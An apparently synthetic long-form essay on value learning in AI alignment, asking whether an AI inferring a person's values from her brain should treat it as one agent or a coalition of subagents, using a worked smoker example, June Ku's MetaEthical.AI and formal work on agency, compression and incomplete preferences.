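# One Agent or Several: Attributing Values to a Single Brain

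## Why the number of agents in a brain matters

Value learning is the branch of AI alignment research that tries to give an AI system goals the people it serves would endorse. Nobody has written a complete list of human values, so many proposals have the AI infer them from evidence about people, such as what they choose and say. The most ambitious proposals have the AI infer values directly from the brain. A brain is a physical system, but it also carries out something like a procedure for making decisions. A *decision algorithm* is a formal description of how that procedure turns inputs, beliefs and preferences into choices. An AI that found the right decision algorithm for a person's brain could learn from it what that person wants.

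Before a machine can act on what a person wants, it has to determine how many agents are in that person's brain. A smoker who has resolved to quit, for example, might go days without a cigarette, then go out with friends, watch them light up, and smoke. She may be one agent who sometimes slips, or two agents, one of which wants cigarettes and sometimes gets its way. People talk both ways ("I was weak", "part of me wanted it"), and it rarely matters which they pick, but it matters when a machine will act on the answer.

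An *agent* here is a system whose beliefs and goals usefully explain what it does. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* models an agent with two functions. A credence function gives the agent's degree of belief in each proposition, and a *utility function* represents its goals by assigning outcomes numbers that rank them against each other. The agent acts to make this number as high as it can, on average. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes preferring one option to another as finding it more desirable or choice-worthy.

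A *subagent* is a part of a mind that can itself be described as having beliefs and goals. The essay *Subagents, akrasia, and coherence in humans* gives the example of a "default planning subagent", a module that looks for the best thing to do and does it. According to the essay, it is tempting to talk of subagents because people sometimes notice that they are acting in a nonsensical way and carry on regardless. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats the idea more formally. It starts from the hypothesis that larger agents consist of interacting subagents, each with its own preferences and ways of learning, and asks how probability theory could describe the way they combine into one agent.

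There are two ways to describe the smoker's brain. A *unitary attribution* describes it as carrying out one decision algorithm with one set of values. A *coalition attribution* describes it as several subagents plus a rule for how they interact.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives AI designers a reason to care about this question. It argues that people hold several layers of preference at once, and that a method that collapses the layers into one objective will favour whichever signals are easiest to observe or optimise. In its example, a person pursues income to support a family, but the extra work undermines that same commitment. Layers of preference need not be separate agents, but the smoker shows the same danger, because her cigarette purchases leave a record and so could count for more than her regret the next morning, which mostly goes unrecorded.

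### A specification in code

MetaEthical.AI, which June Ku developed in public between 2019 and 2021, is the most explicit attempt to specify the brain-reading project from start to finish. In *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment*, Ku (2019) set out to turn the philosophical problems of getting an AI to share human values into engineering problems. The specification is a program in setlX, a language based on set theory, with philosophical commentary between the procedures. It takes for granted a computer with no limits on time or memory, and a full causal model, at the lowest physical level, of the world and of every adult human brain.

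Nobody could run the program. Ku says that the only strictly uncomputable step is Kolmogorov complexity (the length of the shortest program that produces some data), which a finite approximation could replace, but that the rest may be "super-duper exponentially exponential" in its demands. Automated tests covered around 42% of the procedures, mostly the easy ones, because code for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one. The program serves as a definition of the target. Ku grants in a later discussion that a practical AI would make its best guess from ordinary data about people, but it would still need an accurate concept of what it is guessing at. Better data won't correct a definition that gets the number of agents wrong.

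The clearest outline of the steps is in Ku's (2019) *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley*. It begins with a causal model of the brain in the computer scientist Judea Pearl's sense, which is a set of variables and the functions by which each depends on others. For the smoker, the model specifies what her neurons would do next from any state and under any input, including in situations that never occurred. A recording of her actual life would not be enough, because the method uses responses to all possible inputs.

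The decision algorithm comes next. It is a tuple, an ordered list of components, and it describes the brain in terms of credences and preferences, whereas the causal model describes only physical states. Some preferences are about what to do. Others are *higher-order preferences*, which are about what to prefer or how to decide, such as a smoker's wish that she did not want cigarettes.

An *implementation function* then ties the algorithm to the brain by mapping each of the brain's physical states to a state of the algorithm. There are two routes from a brain state to a decision event, and Ku requires that they always arrive at the same result. Write *b* for a brain state, *T* for the brain's causal transition to its next state, *D* for the algorithm's transition and *f* for the implementation function. Leaving inputs aside, the requirement is

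f(T(b)) = D(f(b)).

Suppose a friend lights a cigarette next to the smoker. On the left-hand route, the physics runs first, and the AI then translates the outcome as a decision to take a cigarette. On the right-hand route, the AI first translates her present brain state into beliefs and desires (she believes cigarettes are on offer and wants one with a certain strength), and the algorithm then computes her decision. If the two routes ever lead to different decisions, her brain is not carrying out that algorithm.

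Ku takes this part from the philosopher David Chalmers and combines it with Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of explaining a system by treating it as having beliefs and desires. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition* (2012), Chalmers holds that a physical system implements a computation when its causal structure mirrors the computation's formal structure. He was answering John Searle, who had argued that his wall could count as running the word processor Wordstar under a suitable interpretation. Chalmers replies that states are easy to map, but the transitions between them are harder to match because they must hold reliably for every state the computation could be in. A computation whose state has 1,000 components with ten possible values each imposes at least 10^1000 constraints, which a wall will not meet.

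That reply rules out every system implementing every computation, but it still allows one system to implement several. The computer on Chalmers's desk was running a text editor and a clock at once, along with sub-computations of each, and he accepts that no canonical mapping picks out "the" computation an object performs. His preferred formalism also splits a system's state into components, each of which would naturally correspond to a distinct physical region. A description of the brain as two interacting deciders could therefore satisfy the implementation condition just as well as a description of it as one decider, and both could be true of the same brain.

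Something else has to pick the winner, and for this Ku's outline lists four criteria:

- The algorithm should achieve a high rate of compression, meaning that it captures the brain's causal transitions far more briefly than a neuron-by-neuron account would.
- It should be probabilistically coherent, including with the causal models that it represents.
- It should be instrumentally rational, so that its choices serve its utility functions, first-order and higher-order alike.
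- It should be ambitious, explaining as much as possible of what the brain does.

Coherence and rationality together amount to *charity*, the principle of preferring attributions that portray a system as more coherent and rational. Ku defends this principle in a discussion of consciousness, arguing that an interpreter needs a compelling reason to choose an interpretation on which a person nearly always says false things over one on which she often speaks the truth.

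These criteria conflict in the smoker's case. An algorithm that covers only her abstinent days would be very coherent but would explain nothing she does on Fridays. One that also covers Fridays would be less coherent, because it has to account for her throwing out her cigarettes on Monday and asking for one at the end of the week. Deciding how much coherence to give up for more coverage is a large part of any test between rival attributions.

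The algorithm found this way is only syntax, a structure of symbols that play the roles of beliefs and desires. A second stage gives the symbols meaning. In Ku's account, sense data refer to their own occurrence, and all other content is built from them through logical and causal combinations, such as "the cause of this and that sensory state". This is how the symbol in the smoker's preferences comes to be about cigarettes.

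### Future selves in parliament

On Ku's view, the AI should not serve the smoker's present utility function as it stands, because people make mistakes about what to value. Ku therefore defines a brain's *rational utility function*. As a first approximation, this is the utility function that the brain's decision algorithm would arrive at if it made more optimal higher-order decisions, meaning decisions about what to value or how to decide, while avoiding unrelated distortions of value. A distortion is a change in value that comes from anything other than satisfying the person's own higher-order criteria, for instance from noise, bias or association. If the smoker comes to prize cigarettes because she associates them with a friend she loves, that is a distortion unless the change meets her own standards for what to value.

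A reader of the outline objected that one person's bias may be another person's taste, and that much of what makes people unique seems to lie in their distortions. Ku answered that distortion is relative to the individual's own higher-order criteria, which probably overlap a good deal between humans but need not be the same for everyone. That answer is fair as long as each person has one set of criteria. If a brain contains two agents, "her own standards" might be the standards of only one of them.

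The final version of the definition is more elaborate. Ku had tried to extract the higher-order criteria from the brain and operate on them directly, and gave this up because the brain seemed too messy. Instead, the AI simulates all possible continuations of the person, the many ways in which she could go on from here. It then applies a social welfare function, a rule for turning many rankings of outcomes into one, to the utility functions of these continuations. Three things determine how much each continuation counts:

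- *Optimality of prescriptions* is how well the continuation satisfied the person's own higher-order decision criteria.
- *Agential identity* is how free it is of unrelated distortion, so that the result reflects her dispositions and not those of "a stranger or a funhouse mirror distortion".
- *Likelihood* is how probable the continuation is.

Ku calls this a parliamentary procedure. Here is how it could work with invented numbers, assuming for simplicity that the three weights multiply. In one continuation, the smoker spends a quiet month thinking about what she wants and decides to abstain. This continuation scores 0.9 for optimality, 0.9 for identity and 0.3 for likelihood, for a combined weight of 0.243. In another, she drifts into valuing cigarettes after a summer of evenings with smokers. That one scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.6, for a combined weight of 0.06. The second continuation gets about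 a quarter of the first one's weight, even though it is twice as likely.

Ku uses a social welfare function again to combine values across people. Ku first translates each person's rational utility function into terms of events in the world, so that different people's values can be compared, and then applies the social welfare function to get an ethical goal for the AI. This goal is meant to be a kind of centre of gravity among those values.

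So the scheme aggregates across people and across each person's possible futures, but not across the parts of a person at a single time. Each member of the smoker's inner parliament is a possible future version of the whole person. Ku's outline defines a brain's decision algorithm as "the one that best satisfies" the criteria, and the code also associates each brain with a single decision algorithm.

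Under this scheme, her craving might enter the one utility function as a taste for smoking in company, count as a failure of instrumental rationality, or drop out of the algorithm altogether as something the brain does that her values don't explain. None of these options treats the craving as an agent with its own values. It could still have an indirect influence, because some continuations come to value smoking, but those continuations carry weight only so far as they satisfy the single algorithm's higher-order criteria. This is right if the smoker is one agent, since her habit should not help decide whether it is a good habit, but if the craving is an agent too, the procedure evaluates it by another agent's standards.

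Paul Christiano's "indirect normativity" proposal extrapolates a person's values by simulating the whole person. Ku objects to building on the "entire, contradictory kludgy mess of a human brain" when one could isolate the person's normative reasoning and extrapolate from that. The objection has force because simulating the whole person would also simulate their biases, but Ku assumes that the brain contains a single body of normative reasoning to isolate.

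### Two rules that are easy to confuse

A coalition attribution needs some account of how the subagents relate to each other, and two rules are easily confused here. The *interaction rule* describes how the subagents actually determine what the person does. It is a fact about the brain that an experiment could in principle uncover. The *aggregation rule* specifies how to combine the subagents' values into one set of values for the person. This rule defines what would count as serving her, and brain scans alone can't establish it.

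Economists have worked with a version of this distinction. In *Choice, Rationality and Welfare Measurement*, Green and Hojman (2007) explain a person's choices as a compromise among several conflicting preference relations, which can account even for choices that no single consistent ranking could produce. They infer the underlying preferences from her choices and use them to judge whether a change makes her better or worse off. Usually more than one set of preferences fits the data, so the method gives bounds on the change in welfare rather than an exact figure.

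The interaction rule determines what the smoker does, but the outcome may not be what she values. Suppose a tobacco company's advertising makes the sight of a lit cigarette twice as compelling to her. The interaction rule has changed and she now smokes more, but few people would conclude that smoking has become better for her.

### The smoker in numbers

The example needs only three options: abstaining, chewing nicotine gum and smoking. When no cue is present, the smoker abstains. When friends light up, she smokes. Under the coalition attribution she has a planning part and a craving part, with these utilities:

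| Option | Planning part | Craving part |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Abstain | 10 | 0 |
| Nicotine gum | 7 | 6 |
| Smoke | 0 | 10 |

The utilities above carry more information than a ranking. A reader of Ku's outline pointed out that you can't tell from a ranking of outcomes alone whether a middling outcome beats a coin flip between the best and the worst, and Ku agreed to have the orderings range over lotteries, meaning gambles among outcomes. With these utilities, the planning part would prefer gum to a coin flip between abstaining and smoking, since 7 is more than the flip's average of 5. It would be indifferent only if the chance of abstaining rose to 70%. The craving part would be indifferent between gum and a 60% chance of a cigarette. We can't tell from the table whether a 10 for one part matters as much as a 10 for the other.

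The interaction rule in this example is crude. The planning part decides unless there is a cue, in which case the craving part decides. Whichever part decides picks its favourite option, so the smoker never chooses gum, even though both parts like it fairly well.

The unitary attribution has to fit the same behaviour with one set of values, and there is more than one way to do it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) begins with almost the same person, someone who smokes every day but regrets it and wishes to quit. An algorithm that took all her choices as optimal would conclude that she wants to smoke. The paper's model allows for false beliefs and for hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives rewards extra weight when they are close, so that people abandon their earlier plans when the moment comes. On that reading, the smoker has the planning part's values,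 but a bias keeps her from acting on them. Even with these biases in the model, a few observed actions often don't identify a single set of preferences, and people who look at the same actions also explain them in different ways. Another unitary reading of this smoker is that she makes no mistake and simply likes to smoke in company and abstain alone.

Suppose she has an AI assistant that runs her calendar and shopping and has been told to serve her values. Friends invite her to a bar terrace on Friday, where everyone will be smoking. If the assistant treats her as one agent with the planning part's values and a weakness for cues, it should try to keep her away from the cue by proposing the cinema or finding friends who don't smoke, with gum as a fallback. If it treats her as one agent who likes smoking in company, it should accept the invitation and make sure she has cigarettes. Under the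 coalition attribution, it can no longer dismiss the craving part's 10 as a malfunction or the planning part's 10 as a passing mood. Gum, which is neither part's first choice, becomes a serious candidate for what she as a whole values most, depending on how the assistant combines the two columns. The assistant might well accept the invitation and put a packet of gum in her bag.

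## How a method could choose between one algorithm and several

An AI that reads the smoker's values off her brain needs some way to score rival descriptions of it. Of the four criteria in Ku's outline (compression, coherence, instrumental rationality and ambition), compression has the most exact form. Statisticians know it as minimum description length. The best model of some data is the one with the smallest total of

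bits to state the model + bits to state what the model fails to predict.

The second term comes from the probabilities the model assigned to what happened. Recording an event that had probability *p* under the model takes log₂(1/*p*) bits, so an event predicted with certainty takes none and one given a probability of one half takes one bit. An elaborate model takes more bits to state, so it gives a shorter total only if its better predictions save more bits than it adds.

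### A hundred choices

Suppose the AI has a record of 100 of the smoker's choices. In 50 of them friends were lighting up, and she smoked every time. In the other 50 there was no cue, and she abstained every time. Gum was on offer throughout and she never took it. Four models of her are:

- *Noise*: the cue plays no part, and she smokes or abstains at random with equal odds.
- *Taste*: she has one utility function, which ranks smoking first when the cue is present and abstaining first when it isn't.
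- *Slip*: she always wants to abstain, and the cue triggers a mistake.
- *Coalition*: one subagent wants to abstain, another wants to smoke, and the cue decides which of them is in control.

A model's length depends on the language used to state it. In an invented language, naming an option might take 2 bits, naming the cue 5 bits, and each structural word ("random", "wants", "mistake", "in control") 2 bits.

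| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total | What she values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Noise | 6 | 100 | 106 | Nothing in particular |
| Taste | 11 | 0 | 11 | Smoking in company, abstaining alone |
| Slip | 13 | 0 | 13 | Abstaining |
| Coalition | 15 | 0 | 15 | Two sets of values, still to be combined |

Compression rules out the noise model. By the usual convention, a model's prior probability halves with each extra bit of length, so the taste model's 95-bit lead over the noise model gives odds of about 4 × 10^28 to one. The taste model leads the coalition model by only 4 bits, or odds of 16 to one, and that lead depends on the vocabulary. If the language had a 2-bit word for "two parts, with the second in control when", the coalition model would also shrink to 11 bits. A longer record wouldn't help either. After 200 choices of the same kind, the noise model would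 be another 100 bits behind, but the gaps between the other three, on which the assistant's plans for Friday entirely depend, would stay the same because all three predict every choice.

Compression also discards information that the assistant needs. Gum looked like a serious compromise because of the utilities that both parts assigned to it, but no choice in the record depends on those numbers. Including them would add bits without saving any elsewhere, so the shortest coalition model leaves them out.

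### Counting goals in real behaviour

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) used similar accounting to decide whether something is an agent at all. It compared two explanations of a triangle's path around a small grid with four coloured balloons. A *device* follows a table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. An *agent* heads for one of the balloons, with occasional errors. Each explanation started with a probability of one half, which Bayes' rule then updated. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the device explanation fit better, needing 26 bits against 54 for the agent (converted from the paper's figures). In another run, the triangle made for one balloon and then turned towards a different one. Explaining this path took 133 bits with a fixed-goal agent, 93 with a device and 44 with an agent that could switch goals.

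So a single agent that changes its mind can be the best description, but only if it does so rarely. In their scheme, encoding a switch at step *t* takes about log₂(*t* + 1) bits, plus one more bit to say which of two goals comes next. Suppose the smoker's 50 cued choices fall on ten evenings out, five to an evening. She then switches about twenty times, at an average of just over 6 bits. The total is about 125 bits, which is more than treating each choice as a coin flip would take. Encoding a switch takes few bits only when the model includes whatever triggers it.

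Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, built a model that learns the trigger. It gives an animal several reward functions, each of which scores every action in every place. A small neural network uses the animal's history to estimate which reward function is active, so it serves as the interaction rule. They fitted the model to data from ten thirsty mice that explored a maze of 127 locations in the dark for seven hours. With three reward functions, the model found one that leads to the water, one that leads back to the entrance and one that spreads exploration around the edges.

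Whether the mice had three goals is much less clear. On data held back from training, the average log-likelihood per step rose from −0.87 with one reward function to −0.65 with three and −0.52 with six. Sheng and colleagues chose three because the maze offered only two obvious things to do, the gains began to level off at four, and earlier work had used three. When they applied the model to recordings of people operating a robot arm, the fit kept improving up to six reward functions without levelling off. They reported four for that data because with more than four, the segments became too short to name.

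Counting the length of the model along with the length of the data is supposed to settle how many goals to use, and a rough calculation for the mice shows how. The data amount to 119,000 steps, and a common rule adds half of log₂ of that, about 8.4 bits, for each number in the model. A reward function for this maze has up to 508 numbers (127 places times four actions), so it adds about 4,300 bits. The fourth reward function shortens the description of the data by about 10,100 bits and the fifth by 7,100, so both save more than they add. The sixth saves 4,200, roughly what it adds. That would give the mice five goals. But the network that switches between the goals has about 50,000 numbers of its own, which add some 420,000 bits under the same rule. Five goals save only 56,000 bits over one, so the count falls back to a single goal. Parameter counts probably overstate how much information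 a trained network holds, so I would put little weight on either answer. Still, the number of goals depends heavily on how many bits the method counts for the interaction rule.

The nature of the goals is also open to interpretation, because the same movements can fit different labels. *Multi-intention Inverse Q-learning for Interpretable Behavior Representation* (2023), which also models mice in a labyrinth, labels the pull back to the entrance "tired", while Sheng and colleagues label it "home". Tiredness sounds like a passing state of one animal, while wanting to go home sounds like one of several goals.

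### Any coalition is also one algorithm

Suppose the bits did come out in favour of a coalition. A defender of the unitary view could still turn the coalition into one algorithm by stacking its parts. Let the planning part have the implementation function f₁ and the transition D₁, and let the craving part have f₂ and D₂. Define the composite's state as the pair of the parts' states, f(b) = (f₁(b), f₂(b)), and let its transition D update each part by that part's own rule. If each part satisfies Ku's condition that the two routes from a brain state agree, then

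f(T(b)) = (D₁(f₁(b)), D₂(f₂(b))) = D(f(b)),

so the composite satisfies it too. The interaction rule becomes the composite's last step, the one that turns two proposals into an action. If the parts influence each other, each part's transition can take the whole pair as its input, and the argument still goes through.

The composite's description is only slightly longer than the coalition's, because it adds just a fixed instruction to treat the coalition as one machine. The composite also has a utility function, which uses the planning part's column of numbers when there is no cue and the craving part's column when there is one. This is the taste model with the numbers filled in. We can therefore always describe the smoker as a single agent, so the existence of such a description is no evidence that she has a single set of values worth serving.

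Conversely, a single agent can be described as several. *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* represents an agent as a probability distribution that gives higher probability to the outcomes the agent favours more. To combine subagents, it raises each one's probabilities to a power equal to its weight, multiplies them and rescales the result. It proves that any such agent can be split into any number of distinct subagents. Take a smoker who puts 40% on abstaining, 20% on gum and 40% on smoking. Two equally weighted subagents with probabilities of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 and of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3, in the same order, combine to give exactly her distribution. So do two with about 78%, 13% and 9% and about 9%, 13% and 78%.

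One could reject arbitrary splits by requiring every member to gain from joining. In the same paper, a member gains if outcomes drawn from the combination have a higher average log probability, under that member's own distribution, than outcomes drawn from that distribution. The milder pair above fails because each part's average drops from −0.87 to −1.24. With two possible outcomes, no two distinct subagents can both gain, but with three or more outcomes, all members of some groups can. Even a group that passes need not match anything identifiable inside the system, as the paper notes.

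Formal work on the intentional stance leaves the same gap. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) works out which beliefs one can consistently attribute to a system, but gives no way to tell which consistent attribution is better. Its sequel, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), holds that one can generally interpret a given system as an agent in many ways.

### Values and the machinery that acts on them

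The taste, slip and coalition models all divide the smoker into things she wants and machinery that turns wants into actions. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that an observer can't use simplicity to determine how to separate the two. It describes a person by a reward function *R*, which scores the actions available in each situation, and a *planner* *p*, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. An observer who knows the person's behaviour π completely still knows only that p(R) = π. Any reward function satisfies this equation for some planner, because a planner could produce π whatever its input.

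The usual remedy is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann show that it fails, by building absurd explanations out of the behaviour itself. For the smoker, they would be:

- She wants nothing, and her planner simply produces what she does.
- She is perfectly rational and wants exactly what she does, with a reward of 1 for her actual choice in each situation and 0 for anything else.
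- She is perfectly anti-rational and hates exactly what she does, and her planner always picks the worst option.

A short program converts any explanation that fits her behaviour into any of these absurd ones, so none of them can be much longer than the shortest explanation. Another short program takes the true explanation and reverses both what she wants and what her planner pursues. The reasonable explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to record how strong each bias is and it rests on contested judgements about what is rational. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this informally and present it as a conjecture. Even without the conjecture, the sign flip means that a preference for short explanations can't reliably distinguish what she wants from its opposite. The perfectly rational reading is also troubling because it is the taste model, which had the lowest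 total in the table.

Without further assumptions, an AI can't even limit the harm it might do. Whatever policy it follows, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the AI's regret (its shortfall from the best it could have done) at least half the largest possible regret.

A coalition model adds another unknown, the rule for how the parts interact, and a change to the values, the planners or this rule can be offset by a change to another. For example, one could reverse the craving part's utilities in the coalition model of the smoker, so that it hates cigarettes, and change the interaction rule so that a cue makes her do whatever that part likes least. The new model would make the same predictions and be about as short. But the "craving" part would now want her to abstain, and an assistant that wanted to help it would throw out her cigarettes.

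Simplicity does help determine the number of subagents. Including a third subagent that never gets control makes the description longer without improving its predictions, so a short description leaves it out. But the sign flip shows that simplicity doesn't reveal what the remaining subagents want.

Armstrong and Mindermann's observer sees only behaviour, while Ku's AI would also see the brain. Seeing the brain should rule out some absurd interpretations. If the smoker's brain has states that track how good a cigarette would be, and her choices follow them, then the claim that she wants nothing leaves those states unexplained. The sign flip is harder to rule out, because one can relabel "good" as "bad" and "choose" as "avoid" without changing any physical transition. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a method needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about rewards or planners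 that no observation can supply. They point out that people must already share some of these, since people often agree about who is behaving irrationally. A method that looks for coalitions would also need normative assumptions about interaction rules. One plausible assumption is that a rule may hand control to a subagent or weigh subagents against each other, but may not invert what they want.

### When several agents count as one

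Jan Kulveit, who leads a research group on systems composed of humans and AIs, thinks the underlying theory is missing. His *Hierarchical Agency* calls for a mathematics of agents made of agents, such as corporations made of departments or people made of conflicting desires. He wants the whole and its parts to be the same type of mathematical object, with something like goals and beliefs at every level, and the theory to be able to describe conflicts between levels. Voting theory falls short because it takes in agents and produces a contract rather than another agent. Game theory handles agents on the same level well, but he knows of no equally good theory of the relation between a whole and its parts.

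Kulveit uses an informal test for now. He told Filan in *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* that he calls something an agent when it can be described briefly and efficiently in terms of beliefs and desires. A person and her parts can both be agents by this test, and he admits that he has no satisfactory account of what makes a collection of agents a real higher-level agent.

Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, responded to Kulveit's dialogue with a toy model of *collective intent*. A decision *d*\* shows intent if some beliefs and some utility function *u* make it the only decision that maximises

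E[u(o)], where w ~ ζ(d) and o ~ G(d, w).

Here ζ gives the agent's beliefs about the state of the world *w*, which may depend on its own decision, and *G* is the known process that produces the outcome *o*. To test a set of agents, one treats their combined choices as a single decision and everyone else's choices as part of the world.

In Kosoy's example, two agents can each choose heads, tails or the flip of a fair coin, and both choose the flip. Each agent can have intent individually. Suppose one agent gets 1 point if the results match and 0 if they don't, as in matching pennies, and believes that whenever it picks a definite side the other will pick the opposite. Heads and tails are then worth 0 and the flip is worth 1/2, so the flip is its only best choice. A similar utility function and belief can explain the other agent's choice, but no utility function makes two flips the pair's only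 best choice. Two flips give each of the four combined results a probability of 1/4, so the pair's expected utility is the average of the four results' utilities. That average can't exceed the largest of the four, which the pair could have secured by picking definite sides. If both had picked heads, the pair would have had collective intent, with a utility function that rewards only double heads.

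Kosoy calls the model extremely simplistic but sees a possible benefit for alignment. A good answer might remove the worry that humans are several agents, because one could arguably still regard them as single agents. If the smoker's two parts are treated as the set and her whole pattern of responding to cues as their decision, the result depends on how outcomes are defined. If outcomes include the company she was in, the parts have collective intent, because a utility function that rewards smoking with friends and abstaining alone makes her pattern uniquely best. If outcomes include only whether she smoked, the parts fail the test. Her pattern then yields an even mix of smoking and abstaining, and no utility function makes that mix better than both smoking and abstaining. Applying the test therefore requires first deciding whether her company is part of the outcome, which is close to the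 original question of whether she has a taste for company or a weakness for cues.

Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) offer a more developed test in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*. They count a group as one agent if a simpler model with a single goal-directed agent still predicts the group's behaviour after someone intervenes on its members. They also have to exclude trivial agents, because anything maximises a utility function that values every outcome equally. A non-trivial agent must behave differently when its circumstances change.

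The method was tested on a simulation of five countries with 1,000 citizens in total, where each country's citizens vote on how much to pollute. The test was whether a model that treats each country as one agent could predict pollution levels after the citizens' preferences changed. Under the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism, which makes voters pay for the effect of their votes on others, the model's error was 95% lower than that of a baseline that assumed no change. Under median voting it was 89% lower. When a random citizen dictated the outcome, the model's error was 9% higher than the baseline's, though that may partly reflect the particular utility formula assumed for countries.

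Whether members form one agent therefore depends a good deal on the interaction rule. The smoker's rule is also a dictatorship, but the cue determines which member is the dictator. An observer who can see the cue can predict her as a single agent, but she looks much more like the country with a random dictator to an observer who can't.

Jørgensen and colleagues also analyse actor-critic systems, a common design in machine learning. The actor picks actions that the critic scores highly, and the critic tries to predict rewards accurately. Neither part pursues reward, but Jørgensen and colleagues prove that, in a one-step version, a single agent maximising reward faithfully summarises the pair. I think this is a serious warning for coalition attributions. A method that combined the values of the two parts would find the goals of high scores and accurate scores, but miss the whole system's goal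 of maximising reward. Separable parts in a brain are therefore not enough to show that a person's values are those of her parts.

### Which criteria can favour several agents

Compression can favour a description with parts when the same few rankings recur in many situations. Ranking three options takes log₂6, or about 2.6 bits. If the AI has watched the smoker in 20 kinds of situation, storing a separate ranking for each takes about 52 bits. If only two rankings ever appear, the AI can store both and use one bit per situation to record which applies, for about 25 bits. The description with parts is shorter when there are four or more situations. But a composite algorithm can store the same two rankings and switch between them using the same number of bits, so compression supports this structure but doesn't show that the rankings belong to two agents.

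Charity helps less. It favours the taste model when applied to the whole smoker, because on that model she never errs, even though the slip model is closer to how she would describe herself the next morning. When applied to her parts, it favours the coalition model, since each part is perfectly consistent. But an interpreter can always restore consistency by assigning any awkward choice to a new subagent, so charity needs a penalty for each subagent. Ambition has a similar problem. It favours the coalition model, which explains the goal behind the craving, over the slip model, which treats the craving only as error. But a sufficiently ambitious interpreter could also make subagents of the brain's systems for regulating breathing and body temperature.

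The best evidence for several agents would come from the brain's causal structure, because the models can make different predictions about it. Suppose a nicotine patch lowers the craving part's utility for a cigarette from 10 to 5 and changes nothing else, so that its favourite option is now gum, at 6. When the smoker's friends light up on Friday, the coalition model predicts that she will take gum for the first time on record. The slip model, on which the cue sets off smoking, predicts that she will smoke, or that she will abstain if the patch blocks the slip. When the AI had only the 100 choices, the utilities for gum added bits without helping to explain them, but now they affect what the coalition model predicts.

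A taste model can match this prediction by using the craving part's utilities whenever the cue is present. To tell one agent with changing tastes from a coalition, the AI would have to look for two deciders that exist at the same time. It might find a component that still ranks smoking first while she is happily abstaining at home. If that component also affected something in the meantime, such as what she notices, and could be altered without altering the planning part, the composite algorithm would still exist but would be an awkward description of two agents. If the ranking appears only when the cue does, one agent with changeable tastes describes her just as well.

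Even this test depends on how the AI divides up the brain. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) argues that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries, and that one reasonable choice of causal variables can reveal an agent where another shows none. The smoker's craving part might appear in a model of the brain built from single neurons but not in one built from whole regions, or the reverse. An AI should be more confident that the craving part exists if it appears in both.

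## What a person's preferences alone can show

Tests of causal structure require access to the brain, but an AI that manages the smoker's calendar and shopping will usually have only a record of what she chose. Such a record may show that a person won't rank two options, much as a committee wouldn't if its members disagreed. To some researchers, this has looked like a sign of several agents.

### Gaps in a ranking

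Preferences are *complete* if, for any two options, the agent likes one at least as much as the other. *Incomplete preferences* leave some pairs unranked, which is different from ranking them equally. In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley tests for the difference by making one option slightly better and checking whether the agent now prefers it. Someone indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will take whichever pot gains an eleventh, but someone torn between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may be just as torn when the egg comes with a dollar.

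No single utility function fits the person torn between the egg and the album. Such a function would have to give the two equal numbers, since the person prefers neither. The egg plus a dollar would then get a higher number than the album, but the person doesn't prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album either.

A set of utility functions can represent a person's incomplete preferences. The person likes *x* at least as much as *y* exactly when every function in the set gives *x* at least as high a number. Danan (2022), in *Partial Utilitarianism*, notes that for gambles over finitely many outcomes, such a set exists whenever the preferences satisfy the usual expected utility axioms except completeness. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences*, derives a similar set for people whose beliefs, like their tastes, may be unsettled.

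People's choices can show that some preferences are incomplete, meaning that they don't rank every pair of options. Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, allow for this by giving each option an upper and a lower utility. They show that even aggregate data can refute the hypothesis that everyone has complete preferences, given an instrumental variable (roughly, an outside factor unrelated to people's tastes). They apply the method to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections.

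### A committee of vetoes

In 2019 the alignment researcher John Wentworth argued that a committee is the natural description of an agent with gaps. Each member maximises its own utility function, and the agent makes a trade only if no member loses by it. Suppose a diner prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom, but won't trade either of them for anchovy or anchovy for either of them. Two members with these invented utilities behave the same way:

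| Pizza | Pepperoni fan | Anchovy fan |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mushroom | 2 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 0 | 2 |

Both members score pepperoni above mushroom, so they allow a trade from mushroom to pepperoni. Any trade to or from anchovy would leave one member worse off, so that member vetoes it and the diner keeps the current pizza.

Wentworth defended committees on the grounds that they don't waste resources. The usual argument for complete preferences relies on money pumps. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) describes these as situations in which an agent ends up paying for something it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. In the classic example, an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and pays a little for each swap until it is back where it started. A veto committee can't be exploited this way, because no member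 ever accepts a loss. Wentworth concluded that an agent doesn't need a single utility function to avoid exploitation, since a committee of maximisers avoids it too.

Wentworth's main real-world example was a financial market. Markets are very hard to exploit, but he argued that a market as a whole generally has no utility function, because what it will buy depends on how wealth is spread among the traders, and that depends on past trades. People's choices also depend on what they have already done. If the smoker has gone most of an evening without a cigarette, she may want to keep it that way, but after one she may want another. Wentworth would treat "none so far" and "one already" as different states, even if the bar terrace looks the same in both. He imagined an AI that reads a person's preferences off a complete brain scan, and he bet that it would find something closer to several negotiating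 optimisers than to a single one.

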